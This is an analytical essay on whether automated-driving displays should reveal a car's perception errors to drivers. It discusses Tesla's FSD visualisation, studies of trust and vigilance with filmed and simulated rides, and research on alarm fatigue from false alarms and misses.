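The same drive shows how much a display of perception errors leaves out. The car took a wrong turn out of a neighbourhood, drove too fast, and went straight on from a turning lane. During a left turn, it stopped dangerously in the middle of the road to wait for an approaching car. It had evidently detected the other car, so an accurate picture of the traffic would have contained no mistake for the driver to find.

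### Shared features and separate conclusions

Reality View has given Musk's health check a new basis. deCourville (2026), in *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car*, writes that it can help people understand how their car perceives the world. 钛媒体 makes the stronger claim that the standing water, potholes and obstacles on the screen are the ones the driving model has recognised, because the picture model and the driving model use the same visual features.

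This does not follow. The driving model computes an action, D(f), from the features f, while the picture model computes a new picture, G(f, y), from f and its previous picture y. Suppose f were just two numbers, f₁ for something solid ahead and f₂ for a dark hollow in the road. The picture model uses both numbers, while the driving model has learned to slow down when f₁ is high and to ignore f₂. A pothole raises f₂ and leaves f₁ at zero. The screen then shows a crisp pothole and the car drives straight into it, although both models received the same features. Tesla's real features don't have such neat meanings, but the two models can still use them differently.

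The two models also learn different tasks. Engineers usually train a picture model to produce realistic images, in which a lawn fills far more pixels than a child 60 metres away. A driving model has to learn to drive well, and for that the child matters far more than the lawn. The picture model may therefore blur a child for whom the car brakes, or draw a detail that doesn't affect the steering.

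The picture model and the driving model share features, so if the encoder, the network that produces those features, loses a cyclist so completely that f is the same as for an empty lane, neither model can recover her from it. The picture model can still draw her by chance, or because she was in the previous picture, but a lasting miss by the encoder should usually leave a gap on the screen. A gap may also come from the picture model alone, while the driving model slows for the cyclist as it should.

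The picture model still has an advantage over the older display, because it at least works from the features that the driving model uses. 钛媒体 reports that Tesla gradually removed the hand-designed lists of objects and lanes from the driving process after version 12 of FSD. A car that drives without such a list can still produce one for the screen, but the list may differ from what the car acts on.

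Tesla could test the stronger claim on recorded drives. Engineers could gradually weaken the traces of a pedestrian in the features and check whether he disappears from the picture at the point where the car stops slowing for him. Outsiders can't do this, and Tesla has not disclosed the encoder's size or internal structure.

The car's plan is easier to display faithfully than its perception. When Merritt parked with version 15, he could see which space FSD had chosen. Tapping another space did nothing, and he had to take over before he could select it. The screen marked the decision itself, so he did not have to infer it from a picture of the car park.

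### The argument for letting errors show

People who want drivers to see perception errors rely on four premises:

1. Errors on the display track errors in driving.
2. Drivers look at the display and compare it with the road.
3. They draw the right general lesson from the mismatches.
4. They then step in where the car needs them, and not everywhere.

Each premise passes on only part of the benefit. Suppose that 50 of 100 driving failures have related errors on the display beforehand. Drivers notice those errors in 20 cases, learn the right lesson in 12 and intervene correctly in 8. Preventing 8 failures in 100 would be well worth having if the display cost little attention. So the argument can survive four rather weak premises, but if one of them is simply false, nothing is left. (A driver who sees at once that a particular pedestrian is missing can skip the general lesson, but she still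 needs the other three.)

Many display errors have causes that never affect the steering, such as a rendering bug or a missing train model, and many driving errors don't appear on the screen. This is an obvious objection to the first premise, but an unreliable signal can still be useful. In the invented table, the car fails to slow for about 1 in 200 of the pedestrians the screen omits and about 1 in 9,800 of those it draws, so a failure is about 49 times as likely when the screen omits the pedestrian. Even so, about 199 of every 200 omissions need no action.

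No published count shows whether a real display does better or worse than this. The manufacturer can find out from its recordings, and it can raise the proportion of informative errors by fixing its graphics.

### Forty minutes of watching

Drivers can learn from an error on the screen only if they are looking at it. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had 22 people monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards it would not handle, which were other cars stopped dangerously at junctions. Their detection rate fell by more than 30% during the drive, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, so the decline was not due to a lack of effort.

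A follow-up with 60 drivers found the same pattern. Drivers often failed to spot hazards that automated cars missed, and they got worse the longer they rode (Rice University, 2019). Most of the decline came after the first ten minutes. Participants who passed a stopped car every two seconds detected a smaller proportion of the hazards than those who passed one every four seconds. This suggests that monitoring overloads people more than it bores them. If so, asking drivers to also compare the road with a screen could make them worse at watching the road.

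The task was harder than ordinary supervision. In the follow-up, each stopped car was visible through fog for about a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out only 38 centimetres into the lane. Real drivers usually have longer to see a hazard, but they also meet far fewer and have less reason to expect one. Neither experiment gave drivers a picture of what the car had detected, so the results show how hard it is to keep watching, but not whether a display would help.

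Evidence from real roads is more encouraging. Lex Fridman, also a researcher at MIT, told Musk in 2019 that his group had examined about 18,900 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's earlier assisted-driving system. The drivers were generally watching the road and took over in time. But if a driver missed a failure and it did no harm, there would be no disengagement to examine. Fridman also said his sample might not be typical of all drivers.

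Some evidence also suggests that errors can keep people alert. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in cars they had to monitor. The automatic emergency braking missed hazards for some, worked perfectly for others, and raised false alarms for the rest. Drivers whose systems were less sensitive were more vigilant and did better during a potentially fatal failure.

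This supports the second premise only indirectly. A driver whose car fails to brake has a strong reason to watch the road. But if a figure vanishes from the screen and the car still drives correctly, she may learn instead that the screen doesn't matter.

### Lessons and interventions

Drivers who do notice mismatches still have to interpret them. Musk told Fridman in 2019 that ordinary drivers would not know what they were looking at if they saw a raw display. He used two development views in his own car, one with boxes and labels over the camera picture and one that combined the input from all the sensors. For ordinary drivers he preferred the clean picture, which let someone with no knowledge of computer vision see whether the car had noticed the vehicle in front.

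Even a driver who understands the picture may generalise wrongly from its mistakes. If pedestrians vanish from her screen on several evenings, the cause could be the low sun, dark clothing or people standing close together. Suppose the software misses 2% of pedestrians in clear light and 6% against a low sun. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to check about 370 pedestrians in each kind of light. A driver who glances at the screen occasionally will not keep such a tally, and she will probably remember the most striking mistakes best.

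Software updates can also make a correct lesson out of date. Kothari notes that FSD 12.5 drove close to kerbs, a fault that earlier versions had overcome. A driver who learned to distrust the car near kerbs before the fault was first fixed would have been wrong until it returned in 12.5, when any driver who had since learned to trust the car there would have been wrong.

The best reply is that drivers don't need such precise lessons. A driver who concludes only that the car detects things poorly when facing a low sun, and watches more closely in the evening, already gets much of the benefit. This broad lesson may also stay true through several updates, since low sun remains a problem for cameras. But a driver who generalizes too far ends up distrusting the car everywhere.

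If the driver in the invented example braked whenever a pedestrian was missing from the screen, she would brake 2,010 times and be right 10 times. Needless braking annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision, so a poor intervention can be worse than none. Musk predicted in 2019 that human intervention would make Teslas less safe by 2020 at the latest. He was wrong about the date, since FSD still requires supervision in late 2026.

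Drivers can also step in too late. In the April 2026 case that Electrek reported, a Texas owner named Brown braked only after his car had driven across the tracks in front of an oncoming train. The touchscreen then showed a question about why Autopilot had disengaged.

When a pedestrian is missing from the screen, however, a driver can prepare to brake without braking yet, by moving her foot over the pedal and keeping her eyes on him. This is only a slight inconvenience in the 2,000 cases in which the car slows by itself. If it cuts her reaction time from a second to half a second, she has about 13 metres in which to decide at 50 km/h, instead of 6.

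## Experiments that show people what the car detects and gets wrong

Few experiments put drivers in charge of a car whose screen shows real perception errors. It is easier to film a drive through a city, run the video through a recognition network and overlay the network's output on it. Participants watch the video at home as if they were riding in an automated car, then fill in a questionnaire. The errors are real, since even good networks miss people and misclassify posts as pedestrians. A group at Ulm University has used this method since 2021.

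All the results from these films are limited by the fact that a person was driving the car. The network never steered or braked, so its errors didn't affect the driving, and a viewer who concluded that they didn't matter would have been right.

### The same ride with eight displays

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people in the United States the same ride through the busy centre of Ulm. Participants were 26 years old on average and had to imagine sitting in a highly automated car. Each saw one of eight versions, with about 27 people per version.

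The versions combined three displays, each of which could be on or off. The detection display coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and road signs yellow. The prediction display put a circle over each pedestrian, and the circle's colour showed whether the network's prediction was crossing, staying on the pavement or uncertain. It also showed the paths of other vehicles as arrows. The planning display showed the car's own path as an arrow. Neural networks produced the coloured regions and the circles, which flickered and contained mistakes, but the researchers drew the arrows by hand because they knew of no method that could work out such paths from camera images alone.

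If seeing the car's errors corrects an inflated view of its abilities, people who see them should rate those abilities lower. Participants rated how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation. The network did not, so lower ratings were more accurate. The average rating was 5.65 among people without the prediction display and 4.51 among people with it. For vehicles, the averages were 5.73 without the display and 5.02 with it.

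Colley and colleagues infer that people without a display trusted the car too much, and they recommend such displays for teaching the public what the technology can do. The lower scores are more realistic, but they came with the prediction display, whose circles mainly reveal errors in predicting what people will do next. The coloured regions, which show directly which pedestrians the network missed, had no significant main effect on this rating.

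Part of the reason may be that the prediction display was unpleasant to watch. It raised ratings of visual clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 out of 7 and of mental workload from 9.89 to 12.40 out of 20, and people may have rated the car lower because they disliked the display. They even rated the steering lower with this display, 5.64 instead of 5.99, although the film was the same. A driver who generalises in this way becomes warier without learning where the car fails.

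It also matters whether viewers can check what the car shows them. Anyone can see that a red post is not a person, but viewers can only guess whether a man at the kerb means to cross. The researchers suggest that the circles made people compare their own guesses with the network's predictions. This takes effort, and the network may be right when the two disagree.

The experiment could reliably detect only large differences between any two of the eight versions. After correction for the 28 possible pairwise comparisons, two groups of 27 people would have to differ in trust by about a full point on the five-point scale to give an 80% chance of a significant result. The averages above each combine four versions, or about 108 people, so they would have to differ by only about 0.4 points. But the researchers tested more than twenty ratings, each for seven possible effects of the displays and their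 combinations. With 140 tests at the usual 5% level, about seven would be significant by chance, so only the largest effects deserve much confidence, including those of the prediction display on clutter and on the pedestrian rating.

Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, but the effect on the pedestrian rating did not clearly return. The 76 American participants, 38 years old on average, each watched both the plain film and the version with all three displays. Workload rose again, from 9.54 to 12.03, and so did clutter. But the score for recognising pedestrians fell only from 5.01 to 4.83, which could easily be chance, and the rise in trust from 3.07 to 3.22 could also be chance.

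The comparison is not exact, because the 2022 averages also include versions with only one or two of the displays. Still, each person in the repeat experiment saw both films, which normally makes a change of opinion easier to detect. Jansen and colleagues count 16 of 20 measures as replicated, but for 13 of those 16 the replicated finding was no significant difference.

The comments suggest one reason the averages hardly move: viewers reacted in opposite ways. One could trust the car "a lot more" after seeing how it interpreted the street, while another found the display stressful and kept expecting the car to hit someone. In both experiments, though, people who had watched the plain film asked for more information about what the car perceived.

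Displays of the car's own path have given contradictory results. In 2022, the arrow lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5, even though the researchers had drawn it themselves and it contained no network errors. In a later experiment by the same group, summarised by Jansen and colleagues, arrows coloured to show uncertainty raised trust but did not change ratings of the car's abilities. Wang and colleagues also found higher trust with a line showing the planned path. No difference between the experiments obviously explains the reversal, which is a good reason not to base a design on any single trust score.

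### Which mistakes people notice

In the second part of their study, Jansen and colleagues recruited 22 participants with flyers at their university and asked each to film a situation that an automated car might find difficult. Participants uploaded their films to a website, where two networks added coloured regions and circles over pedestrians. Processing a five-minute film took about an hour, so participants came back the next day to rate their films with and without the additions.

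Participants noticed many errors. The network marked people in a shop window and pictures of people on a passing bus. It misidentified posts as pedestrians until the camera came closer, and rubbish containers as cars. It also missed real cars, some of them directly in front, and several large lorries. One participant found the number of false pedestrians "shocking".

Yet the average score for recognising pedestrians was 4.73 both with and without the display. This may be because participants rated whether the car recognises all pedestrians, which a network can do even if it also marks a few posts as people. With road signs, participants complained mostly about misses, and the score fell from 5.14 without the display to 3.68 with it. If this explanation is right, viewers drew fairly precise conclusions from the errors, but the questionnaire didn't measure what they had learned about false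 pedestrians. With only 22 participants, this is still a guess.

Other ratings went up, including self-rated awareness, which rose from 16.36 to 20.32, much as it had in the group's 2021 experiment with filmed footage. Participants rated the steering 5.23 without the display and 5.73 with it, the reverse of the 2022 result. With the display, they were also less inclined to think they would have driven better themselves. So a display full of mistakes can improve people's opinion of a car, perhaps because it also shows how much the software gets right. Trust hardly changed, at 3.11 without the display and 3.09 with it.

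The choice of scenes is interesting in itself. Most films showed pedestrians or cyclists, often near stations and bus stops. Of the 22 films, 21 were in daylight and 21 in dry weather. People seem to expect trouble from crowds more than from darkness, rain or low sun, although poor visibility is what NHTSA has been investigating in Tesla's system. A driver with the same expectations would watch the screen most closely in a busy street and relax on an empty road at sunset. (It is also simply more convenient to film on a dry day, so the choice is weak evidence of what people believe.)

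These viewers probably saw more errors than a real car would make, and a carmaker's raw display would look steadier. The networks had not been trained on shaky phone footage with reflections in the windscreen, and they processed each frame separately, without the tracking that smooths a normal display.

### Six rides in three days

Owners see their car's display every day, and their first impression of it may not last. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) therefore had 50 Americans watch videos of six rides over three days, with a commute to work each morning and a commute home each evening. Each video lasted eight minutes and showed the same 2.5-kilometre route in Ulm, driven in the opposite direction in the evening. The display again used coloured regions and icons above pedestrians.

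The detection network performed well on a standard test, where the regions it marked overlapped the correct ones by 86% on average. To reduce flicker, the researchers removed boxes that overlapped others by 95%, which makes this display slightly less raw than the earlier ones.

Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Participants also felt safer, with ratings on a scale from −3 to +3 rising from 0.94 on the first day to 1.60 on the third. They found the car more predictable too. Their workload and self-rated awareness did not change significantly, so the ratings show no sign that three days of seeing errors tired them, although they only had to watch.

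Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to uncertainty builds trust and makes expectations more realistic. Trust rose in their study while people watched a faulty display, but all 50 participants saw the display on every ride, so trust might have risen as much or more without it. The researchers cite a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed level over five days of automated driving. This suggests that repetition alone doesn't always raise trust, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

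It is doubtful that expectations became more realistic. The same networks produced the display on all three days, so if their error rate was roughly constant, trust can have matched it on one day at most. After the first morning, participants also agreed more strongly that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly, even though they had by then watched a network mark a statue as a person and overlook several people at a bus stop.

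A simple explanation is that nothing bad happened, so participants may have learned that a vanishing pedestrian on the display has no consequences. That was true in these films, but believing it can be fatal in a car that drives by its own detections. Six uneventful rides, 48 minutes in total, are also a poor basis for confidence, because that record is still compatible with one failure every 16 minutes at the 95% level.

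Half the participants left comments, which were less positive than the averages. Ten of the 25 wrote that wrong or unstable markings undermined their trust, nine objected to the colours and the flashing, and one reported headaches. Six said they got used to the display, though some of them lost confidence again when new errors appeared in the dark, such as street lights that the network classified as signs. Participants ranked the blue colouring of vehicles first among the parts of the display. Many commenters criticised the flickering icons above pedestrians, and some wanted them removed.

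### One wrong explanation or twelve

The films from Ulm contain many kinds of error in unknown amounts. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, controlled the number of errors. In their study, 39 people sat in a driving seat, wore a virtual reality headset and took three rides of about four minutes each through a simulated city. A voice explained what the car was doing, for example that it was stopping because a cyclist was crossing its lane. Participants were passengers and could not take over.

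On one ride the explanations were vague. The voice called every pedestrian or bicycle a "road user" or "vehicle" and a red light just a traffic sign, so nobody could tell from it when the car had misclassified something. On the other two rides the explanations were specific. On one of these, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong (the voice called a car a van). On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist or reported that a green light was switched off.

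The researchers inserted these errors themselves. They took the lower rate, about 5%, from published results for real classifiers and chose 50% as a deliberately unrealistic contrast. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7. During the ride they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The table gives the averages.

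| | Vague explanations | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety rose by more than a point in the ride with twelve errors, a significant difference from both the ride with one error and the ride with vague explanations. Participants felt significantly less safe with twelve errors than with one. They wanted to take over significantly more with twelve errors than with vague explanations, but not significantly more than with one error.

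In the abstract of the 2024 version, the researchers wrote that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but their table contradicts this. Felt safety was 4.89 with vague explanations and 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly always right, and they report no significant effect of specificity. If anything, passengers felt safer with vague explanations than on the ride with twelve errors. The researchers corrected the sentence in the journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), where they state that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

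In the corrected result, hiding a few harmless errors brought no measurable gain in comfort, while revealing a great many had a clear negative effect. On the ride with twelve errors, 25 comments called the explanations implausible and six expressed distrust. The vague explanations also drew complaints, with six comments calling them unintelligible. One participant, however, preferred them because they were always correct, and felt that the car understood its surroundings better when the voice said "vehicle" instead of "van".

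Omeiza and colleagues suggest that anxiety may jump once errors pass a certain frequency. Testing only two error rates, 5% and 50%, can't show whether it jumps or climbs steadily, and a mediocre perception system would fall between those rates. One error in a ride of four and a quarter minutes amounts to about 14 an hour, and nobody knows how passengers would feel after a week of errors at that rate.

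A more serious problem is that each kind of explanation was shown on a different route. The routes overlapped and contained similar events, but some of the difference in results may come from the streets. Five comments after the ride with twelve errors mentioned aggressive manoeuvres, compared with three and one after the other two rides. Also, every error was a misclassification, so the results do not show how people react to flicker or to a pedestrian who is missing altogether.

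### Separating the errors from the display

A display may reassure people by showing that the car has noticed the traffic, but its errors may worry them. If the display raises trust by 0.4 points and its errors lower trust by 0.4 points, an experiment that compares a faulty display with no display will find no change. The researchers may then conclude that neither the display nor its errors affect trust.

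The two effects may have cancelled out in the 2021 experiment with filmed footage, where the coloured regions left average trust almost unchanged. Colley and colleagues had earlier run a smaller experiment with 32 people and a computer-generated street. The same kind of overlay, probably without recognition errors, raised trust from 4.29 to 5.17 when it covered both road users and signs, though the increase was just short of statistical significance. The overlay thus seemed to reassure people only when it had no errors, which fits the idea that the two effects cancel out, but the experiments used different people and streets.

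By contrast, an experiment from the German Aerospace Center found that marking what the car detects had no significant effect on trust, understanding or awareness. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) asked 114 people online to imagine that they were remote assistants, who help an automated car from a control room when it gets stuck. Each participant saw seven computer-generated scenes with boxes around the detected objects, coloured regions, both, or neither. The detections were perfect. Average trust was 3.23 without markings and between 3.14 and 3.20 with them.

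So a display without errors doesn't always reassure people. But in all seven scenes the car had reached its limits and stopped, which may have mattered more to participants than the boxes. Brandt and colleagues did find a significant overall difference in complacency, which here means people's attitude to their duty to monitor the system. Average complacency was highest with coloured regions (3.14 out of 5) and lowest with boxes (2.75), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

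To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the same ride with no display, with an error-free display and with a faulty display. None of the experiments in this table tested all three.

| Experiment | People | Errors | What the researchers compared | Takeovers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, generated street | 32 as passengers | probably none | four displays and none | no |
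| Colley and colleagues, 2021, filmed street | 41 as passengers | real | display and none | no |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | 216 as passengers | real, except in the arrows | eight combinations, one of them without a display | no |
| Jansen and colleagues, 2024 | 76 and 22, mostly as passengers | real, except in the arrows | display and none | no |
| Jansen and colleagues, 2025 | 50 as passengers | real | earlier and later rides, always with the display | no |
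| Omeiza and colleagues, 2025 | 39 as passengers | staged | vague explanations, few errors, many errors | no |
| Brandt and colleagues, 2025 | 114 as remote assistants | none | three displays and none | no |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 48 as drivers | staged | boxes and planned path, each with and without | yes |

The virtual reality experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of visible errors, because two of its rides gave the same kind of explanations and differed mainly in how many of them were wrong. But the rides also took different routes, which could have affected the results. In the Ulm experiments, the effect of the errors can't be separated from that of the display.

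### From the passenger seat to the driver's seat

Of these experiments, only the one by Wang and colleagues measured whether people took over when they needed to. It compared showing boxes with showing no boxes, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the car's misses from the effect of the display itself either. Some experiments with abstract reliability indicators have also measured takeovers, but those indicators don't show individual errors. The passengers' ratings are only indirect evidence of whether people would intervene correctly.

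The finding that people can spot perception errors without training probably carries over. The participants who uploaded their own films described misses, false detections and misclassifications in some detail, and some noticed that a false pedestrian disappeared as the camera came closer. Musk's view that ordinary drivers wouldn't know what they were looking at is too pessimistic, at least for coloured shapes laid directly over the road.

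But these viewers had been asked to watch closely, and the overlay appeared directly on the object. An error on a dashboard screen is harder to find, because the driver has to look down, match each figure with something outside and look up again. Colley and colleagues compared the two positions in their 2021 experiment with the generated street. Workload was 7.36 out of 20 with a tablet in the middle of the dashboard that marked only moving road users, and 5.70 with the full windscreen overlay. Trust was about half a point lower with either tablet version than with the full overlay. Adding signs made the tablet slightly harder to use and the windscreen slightly easier. The screens in today's cars resemble the tablet, so the windscreen results probably overstate how well those screens work.

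Errors can also draw attention away from the road. One participant in the 2024 study wrote that the flashing had distracted them several times and that they had noticed some cars and pedestrians later as a result. This is a single remark from someone watching a film, but for a driver, such distraction would be a more serious problem than annoyance, and none of the questionnaires would measure how often it happens.

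Some reactions that look bad in a passenger would be welcome in a driver using assisted driving, who has to supervise the car. After the ride with twelve wrong explanations, one passenger told Omeiza and colleagues that he or she had wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching to make sure the car made the right decisions.

The eye-tracking data are weak evidence for the same thing. The researchers measured how far each passenger's gaze strayed from the gaze of a research team member who had kept looking at the lane ahead and at relevant road users. The average distance was 3.20 with twelve errors, 4.37 with vague explanations and 7.66 with one error. The researchers write in their discussion that gaze strayed more on the ride with twelve errors, but that ride has the lowest average in their table. If the table is right, frequent mistakes may have kept passengers' eyes on the traffic.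 However, one person's gaze is an unreliable standard, and each ride had a different route.

A stronger wish to take over is harder to judge. Another passenger wanted more control specifically at traffic lights, after the voice had described working lights as switched off. Advocates of visible errors hope people will learn specific lessons like this, but this one was wrong because the car had responded correctly to every light. In a car that relied on this detection to drive, the same lesson could have saved a life. Passengers couldn't tell from the explanations which kind of car they were in, and a questionnaire about their wishes doesn't measure whether acting on them would have helped.

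The films may be more useful before a drive than during one. Colley and colleagues think carmakers are unlikely to show customers displays that expose their systems' weaknesses, and the 2024 website was partly meant as a substitute that anyone could use at home. A driver who has seen a network overlook a lorry in her own street can learn that such errors happen before she encounters them while driving. The researchers did not test how long the impression lasts or whether it changes anyone's driving, and a public network may make different mistakes from her car's system.

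A better experiment would put drivers in a simulator in which perception errors sometimes lead to driving errors. Some drivers would have a raw display, some a smoothed one and some none, and the researchers would count needless takeovers as well as missed ones. If each driver faced one failure, the experiment would need about 150 drivers per display to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 60% one, whereas Wang and colleagues had twelve. They gave each driver six failures, which yields more data from a small group, but after the first failure a driver has good reason to expect another.

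## Whether visible errors cause alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less and less to a signal because it has so often needed no action. A driver who moves her foot over the brake whenever a pedestrian is missing from the screen will nearly always find that the car slows by itself, and after a few weeks she may stop reaching for the brake.

Alarm fatigue is a large-scale problem in hospitals. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, a study of intensive-care nurses, cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff may face as many as 1,000 in a shift. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition. Their own working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as a weaker response to alarms.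 Of the 27 measures they list, 16 are questionnaires, so much of the hospital evidence concerns how tired nurses feel rather than how often they miss an alarm. The weaker response is what matters for a supervising driver, who can find the screen irritating and still look up in time.

### Other reasons to ignore a signal

An annoyed driver may switch off a beep on the first day, before their response to it could have declined. Anxiety tends to make people respond more. In a study by Omeiza and colleagues, passengers who heard many wrong explanations were more anxious and also keener to take over. A driver distracted by the screen is still responding to it, perhaps too much.

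Fatigue is harder to separate from a justified loss of trust, because both make people respond less. A driver who ignores jitter caused by a graphics bug has correctly learned that it doesn't matter. Responding to a signal is worthwhile if p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the signal matters, L is the harm a response would prevent and c is the burden of responding. If 1 signal in 200 matters, braking every time makes sense only if the harm prevented is more than 200 times as bad as a needless stop. Looking up at the road is almost no burden, since the driver should be watching it anyway. She may therefore be right to stop braking at every flicker, but not to stop looking up.

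### Whether a silent flicker is an alarm

Alarms are designed to demand attention, whereas a flickering figure on the display is silent, requires no response and is usually a by-product of the software. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) classifies alarms by whether the designer intended them, whether the driver can understand why they occurred, and whether they help. The scheme covers unintended signals, including "fortuitous" ones that are both understandable and useful. A pedestrian who flickers in low sun just before the car drives badly would be fortuitous. A parked car that rotates because of a bug would count as a false alarm.

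People can therefore learn to ignore a flicker even if it isn't an alarm in the ordinary sense, but it matters what they stop doing. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, distinguish compliance, which means acting when a signal appears, from reliance, which means staying passive when none does. A steady picture on a driving screen works rather like a green light. A driver could learn to ignore the flicker but still take a steady picture as proof that all is well, which would be the worst combination. She could also stop looking at the screen altogether, losing any useful information it offered but at least no longer relying on it.

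### Forty cues an hour

Serious mistakes by the car are rare, so most visible errors carry little information. For illustration, if the screen shows 2,000 objects an hour and 2% of them are visibly unstable, there are 40 cues an hour, counting each unstable object as one cue. If 1 cue in 200 concerns an object that the car will mishandle, there is one useful cue every five hours on average, and 199 useless ones for each.

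This can happen even if flicker is much more common on objects the car mishandles. In the earlier invented example, too, nearly all the missing pedestrians needed no action. To make half the cues useful, engineers would have to reduce harmless flicker from 1 object in 50 to about 1 in 10,000.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about collision warnings. Collisions are so rare that few alarms are true, even when the sensors are good. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case. It examined 315 warnings from a West African air traffic control system, issued over 11 months, that aircraft were getting too close to each other. Experts judged 313 of them false. Technical faults contributed, so rarity was not the only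 cause.

A display could show instability only for objects near the car's planned path. Suppose this leaves 2 cues an hour in the illustrative drive, and the number of useful cues falls only from 0.2 to 0.15 an hour.

| | All unstable objects | Only those near the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Cues per hour | 40 | 2 |
| Useful cues per hour | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Share of cues that matter | 0.5% | 7.5% |
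| Time between useful cues | 5 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Useless cues for each useful one | 199 | about 12 |

Over 100 hours, this selection removes 3,800 cues, including 5 of the 20 useful ones. One of those 5 might show a child on the pavement who is nowhere near the planned path until she runs. The driver still catches more useful cues with the selective display if she would respond to cues in the full display less than three-quarters as often as to those in the selective one. If she responds to 10% of the 20 useful cues in the full display, she catches 2. If she responds to half of the 15 in the selective display, she catches 7 or 8.

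Better perception alone doesn't solve the problem. If an update halves both the car's mistakes and the harmless flicker, 1 cue in 200 still matters, but the driver now goes ten hours between cues that matter.

### Alarms that drivers can explain

Lees and Lee tested whether it matters if drivers can see why a needless alarm went off. They split 64 drivers into four groups of 16, and each driver spent about 27 minutes in simulated town traffic. Each driver encountered 12 harmless events, such as an oversized vehicle drifting briefly into the lane, and 5 dangerous ones. One group had no warnings, and another heard a tone only before the dangerous events.

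The two remaining groups heard 12 extra tones each, so only 5 of their 17 tones (29%) signalled danger. One group heard the extra tones during the harmless events and could see what had set them off. The other group heard them 100 metres before or after those events, and the tones seemed random.

Both systems had the same proportion of needless alarms, but drivers braked after 82% of the understandable extra tones and only 35% of the random ones. Some of that difference must come from the events, since a vehicle drifting into the lane is a reason to brake with or without a tone. But trust also differed, averaging 3.8 out of 5 with the understandable extra tones, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with the random tones.

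The earlier tones also affected how drivers responded to real danger. In the four dangerous events that developed slowly, drivers who had heard understandable extra tones braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard random tones slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers who had no warning.

If this carries over to screens, most alarm fatigue comes from errors without a visible cause. A driver can see why a pedestrian flickers on the display when a bus shelter half hides him, but not why a parked car is spinning. The carmaker could then reduce fatigue considerably by fixing its graphics, without changing the perception software.

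One reason for caution is that the groups did not differ significantly in the final event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, although the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference. Another is that the understandable tones also made drivers brake more in the harmless events. Lees and Lee could not tell whether these drivers had become better at recognising danger or just quicker to brake. In assisted driving, quicker braking would often mean needless interventions.

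### Missing objects and false ones

In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans’ Trust*, Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) had 80 people do a visual search task while riding in a simulated car that could steer and brake by itself. Each drive included 12 events. Depending on the group, the system made no errors, raised 4 false alarms, missed 4 obstacles, or made 2 errors of each kind. Participants trusted the system significantly less after misses than after false alarms.

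This result does not show that misses cause more alarm fatigue, because the researchers report trust rather than how people responded to later alarms. It is also reasonable to distrust a car that overlooks 4 of 12 obstacles. The researchers also appear to have analyzed each person's two drives as if they came from different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people responded late or not at all after false alarms. After misses, they monitored the system more closely and took over without being asked, which is roughly what a supervisor should do. On this evidence, a phantom pedestrian on the screen is more likely to cause fatigue than a missing one.

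The difference between false alarms and misses may be smaller when the errors are obvious. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of the studies that found false alarms more harmful used difficult detection tasks. It cites a study of easy errors in which misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust. A driver who compares the screen with a clear view of the road is closer to the easy case. The paper also cites a fault-detection task in which missing a fault while highlighting a harmless area did more harm than the two errors did separately. A screen that omits a pedestrian and draws a litter bin as a person makes the same combination of errors.

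Obvious errors can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. Lees and Lee cite research in which people lost trust after a system missed something they had found easily, even though it outperformed them on difficult cases. A driver who sees the screen leave out a lorry in broad daylight may later dismiss the display when it shows a dark-clothed cyclist she hasn't noticed.

### When people keep checking

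False alarms do not always make people indifferent. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which 256 people looked after a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty while the participants also ordered chemicals. The proportion of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

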